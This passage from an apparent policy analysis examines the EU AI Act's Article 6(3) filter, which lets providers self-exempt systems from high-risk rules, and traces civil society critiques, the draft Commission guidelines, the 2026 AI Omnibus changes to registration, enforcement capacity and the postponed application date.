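AlgorithmWatch was fairly positive about what the December 2023 deal would require of high-risk systems. In their press release, Müller and Spielkamp welcomed mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments, public transparency duties for the use of these systems, and new rights for affected people to get an explanation and to complain. But they also listed "major loopholes" that weakened these gains. One was that developers "have a say" in whether their systems count as high-risk, and others were exceptions for national security, policing and migration.

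The press release mentioned the filter in only one clause and covered bans and general-purpose models at much greater length. "Have a say" is also milder than the joint statement's "unilaterally decide" and, if anything, understates the provider's role.

The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe suggested a stricter test. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, it wanted providers to submit a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof that a system was not high-risk, which would have given authorities some evidence to examine. But under the adopted Act, certain deployers write these assessments, each for its own use of a system. A provider would have had to write one before it knew how its customers would use the product, which is the problem AlgorithmWatch had pointed out in 2022.

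By June 2026 AlgorithmWatch was much harsher. In EDRi's joint analysis *The AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations called Article 6(3) "a huge victory for industry lobbyists". They offered no new evidence that lobbying had produced the exemption.

### Who won the registration duty

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) credits campaigners with the main safeguard on the filter, the duty to register exempted systems. Its *Digital Omnibus* claims that civil society organisations "fought tooth and nail" for this duty.

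The timing makes this hard to confirm. The Spanish presidency's compromise of 25 September 2023 already included registration, so any pressure that led to the duty must have come before then. The joint statement was published 18 days before the compromise, but its signatories had asked lawmakers to delete the exemption, which would have left no exempted systems to register.

The registration duty most likely arose because the Council offered it as a lighter substitute for the notification procedure in the Parliament's draft. Campaigners may have strengthened the Parliament's position or asked for registration in private meetings, but Liberties cites no evidence of either. There is a better case that civil society helped save the duty in 2026, when it campaigned specifically to keep it.

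### How wide the exemption is

The Commission missed the February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on Article 6 and published a draft on 19 May, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The Commission interprets the filter narrowly in this draft. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, it does so because the four conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft as quoted on LexBlog. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a human reviewer does not distinguish an exempt system from a high-risk one. The type of human involvement can still help a provider show that its system only does procedural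 or preparatory work.

The draft also limits what a provider can gain by dividing up a product. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system cannot use the exemption if it is part of a larger one whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This rule also covers agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps with some independence. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

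For the recruitment vendor with a CV converter and a ranking tool, selling the two separately may therefore not be enough. If the converter's main purpose is to feed the ranking tool, an authority could argue that it contributes to the ranking. The vendor would have a stronger case if employers also used the converter without the ranking tool, for instance to archive applications.

ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, lists tasks the Commission would exempt, including classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations. These resemble the examples the Council gave in 2022 to justify an exemption.

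Companies could reasonably object that this reading is too strict, since a harmless component might lose its exemption because of what another component does. Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, concludes that the draft makes the high-risk class wider in some areas than the text of Annex III suggested. In education, for example, the draft presumes that systems that track a learner's progress carry out profiling, which rules out the filter. Modulos has a commercial interest in companies needing compliance help, but it also writes that many support tools remain outside the class.

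Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product also counts as intended for high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding those uses. A company that advertises a general assistant to "every department" could therefore be providing a high-risk recruitment tool.

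If authorities follow the draft guidelines, they will resolve much of AlgorithmWatch's worry that consequential systems could escape through vague wording. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers will also be the first to apply the guidelines, and they will be assessing their own products. A narrow reading will restrain providers that want to classify their products correctly, but it will restrain others only if they expect someone to check.

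The final version also seems slow to arrive. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was due by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the guidelines by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention them in its account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act.

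Meanwhile, lawmakers amended Article 6 through the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They kept the filter's four conditions but narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer covers AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

This change was aimed mainly at AI in regulated products, but the new definition applies throughout the Act and so also affects the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure. A provider of software that makes a waterworks more energy-efficient could now conclude that the entry does not cover its product, in which case it would not need to use the filter or register anything. The definition should help companies that did not know what a safety component was, a problem appliedAI had found in its classification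 study. But according to the joint analysis, a great deal now depends on how providers describe their products, which was also the complaint about the filter.

### What the public can see

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for self-exempted systems. It wanted to reduce the burden on providers that had concluded their systems were not high-risk "as they are only used for narrow or procedural tasks", according to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

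This reasoning assumes that the provider's conclusion is correct. Registering a tool that only sorts files has little value for the public, but the duty exists because some providers will be wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not alter which systems the Act regulated or what it required of them. Although that is formally true, more systems could escape the requirements in practice if wrong exemptions became harder to find.

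The Commission did no impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. For the registration duty, there was at least one obvious alternative, a shorter form, which lawmakers later chose.

The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. On 11 February, two days before the deadline for members of the Parliament to submit amendments, EDRi published *AI Omnibus* (2026), an appeal by 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals. The signatories warned that without registration the Act could become a form of self-regulation, and that regulators would find it harder to identify risky systems.

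They also argued that companies would gain almost nothing. According to EDRi, the Commission estimated that a company would save about €100 by not registering. Even if 10,000 companies saved that much, the total would be €1 million, while the Commission expected the whole Omnibus proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million.

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept the duty but shortened the database entry. In the joint analysis that followed in June, AlgorithmWatch and its co-authors welcomed the failure of the Commission's proposal. They wrote that under the proposal, even authorities would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves, which would have made the power to request a provider's assessment much less useful. But they objected that the public entry would no longer include the provider's reasons or the countries where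 it sells the system, and they urged the Parliament to reject the whole Omnibus.

The adopted regulation, dated 8 July, confirms both losses. It deletes point 7 (the summary of grounds) and point 9 (the member states) from the original list that Statewatch reproduces.

The joint analysis omits that point 6 is still in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* and requires the provider to name the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on. The public can therefore still see the legal category of the provider's argument, though not the argument itself.

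| Information on a self-exempted system | Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Amended Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, trade name, intended purpose, market status | In the database | No entry | In the database |
| Condition relied on | In the database | No entry | In the database |
| Summary of the grounds | In the database | No entry | Deleted |
| Countries of sale | In the database | No entry | Deleted |
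| Full assessment | Authorities can request it | Authorities can request it | Authorities can request it |

The remaining entry is enough to expose a crude misuse. If a provider says its product evaluates job candidates and calls this a "preparatory task", a journalist or an inspector can see that something is probably wrong. Subtler cases are harder to spot. An entry might describe a tool that "organises applications for recruiters", which could sort them by date or by predicted quality, and the summary of grounds would often have shown which.

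Without the list of countries, a rejected applicant in Spain can't tell from the database whether Spanish employers can buy the tool, and the Spanish authority can't tell from the entries which products are on its market. Authorities can ask the provider, but they first need to suspect that the product is relevant to them.

To explain the change, the European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital that registration was "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Dropping the list of countries is somewhat defensible, because a provider would have had to update it whenever it entered a new market. The benefit to a company of not publishing its grounds is much less clear, because it still has to write the full assessment before release, and summarising that in a few sentences would take very little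 extra work.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* fairly describes the result: lawmakers stopped one of the Commission's worst proposals, but the deal "still weakens public transparency". In 2023 AlgorithmWatch had called for the exemption to be removed, but three years later it was defending a form that providers fill in when they use the exemption.

### Whether authorities can correct misuse

The joint statement's signatories predicted in 2023 that national authorities would lack the resources to check self-assessments. Two years later, some countries still had no authority in place. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The Parliament and the Council gave the same delays as a reason for amending the Act.

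At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Uuk, member states shared their experience of market surveillance and of the Act's bans, so at least some authorities have begun work. But a country with an authority may still have too few inspectors who understand hiring software or credit scoring.

The Omnibus moves some of this supervision to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. It will also supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a big model developer builds a recruitment assistant on its own model and exempts it, the AI Office will usually be responsible for questioning the exemption, but a national authority will be responsible if a start-up builds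 the same assistant on someone else's model.

The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for these new tasks, which include running a test environment for AI companies. It could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. Those people will have to deal with far more than exemptions under Article 6(3). The estimate is also of little use for judging readiness in the member states, where the Commission expected costs to fall because the AI Office was taking over some of the work.

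The AI Office has strong powers. It can fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, which seems to include the duties to document and register an exemption. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays complying with its orders. If a national authority asks it to act on a system, it must say within four months whether it will, and explain any refusal. A determined AI Office could therefore make careless self-exemption expensive for the largest companies.

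Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could also help find misuse. Under the amended Act, they get a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any power that other laws give them to ask the company directly. The joint analysis warns that the indirect route will make access harder. An equality body that suspects a hiring tool of discriminating would have to rely on an authority that may be short of staff.

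None of these mechanisms has much bearing on the filter yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including the filter, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how many providers use the filter or how often they are wrong. The delay is 16 months, although the joint analysis and Liberties both give 15.

The Commission first wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems can fall under Annex III, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

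They had a reasonable case, because the harmonised standards were very late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding requirements. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, a provider has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing or documentation, and that uncertainty makes an exemption more attractive.

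But a provider doesn't need a technical standard to register an exempted system. Lawmakers could have started registration earlier than the other duties, giving authorities a list of exempted products before they had to inspect anything. Providers would have had to apply the four conditions without final guidelines, so some early entries would probably have been wrong, but those entries would have shown authorities where providers found the conditions confusing.

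If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date of 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A recital in the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold before that date. The joint analysis argues that this encourages companies to release products early.

The recruitment vendor could therefore start selling its ranking tool in November 2027 and leave its design unchanged. The high-risk rules would not yet apply to the product, so the vendor would not need to claim that the ranking was a preparatory task or register the tool in the database. Commercial software rarely stays unchanged for long, so much will depend on which updates authorities treat as significant. Providers and deployers must bring high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities into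 compliance by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes, but there is no such deadline for a private employer's hiring software.
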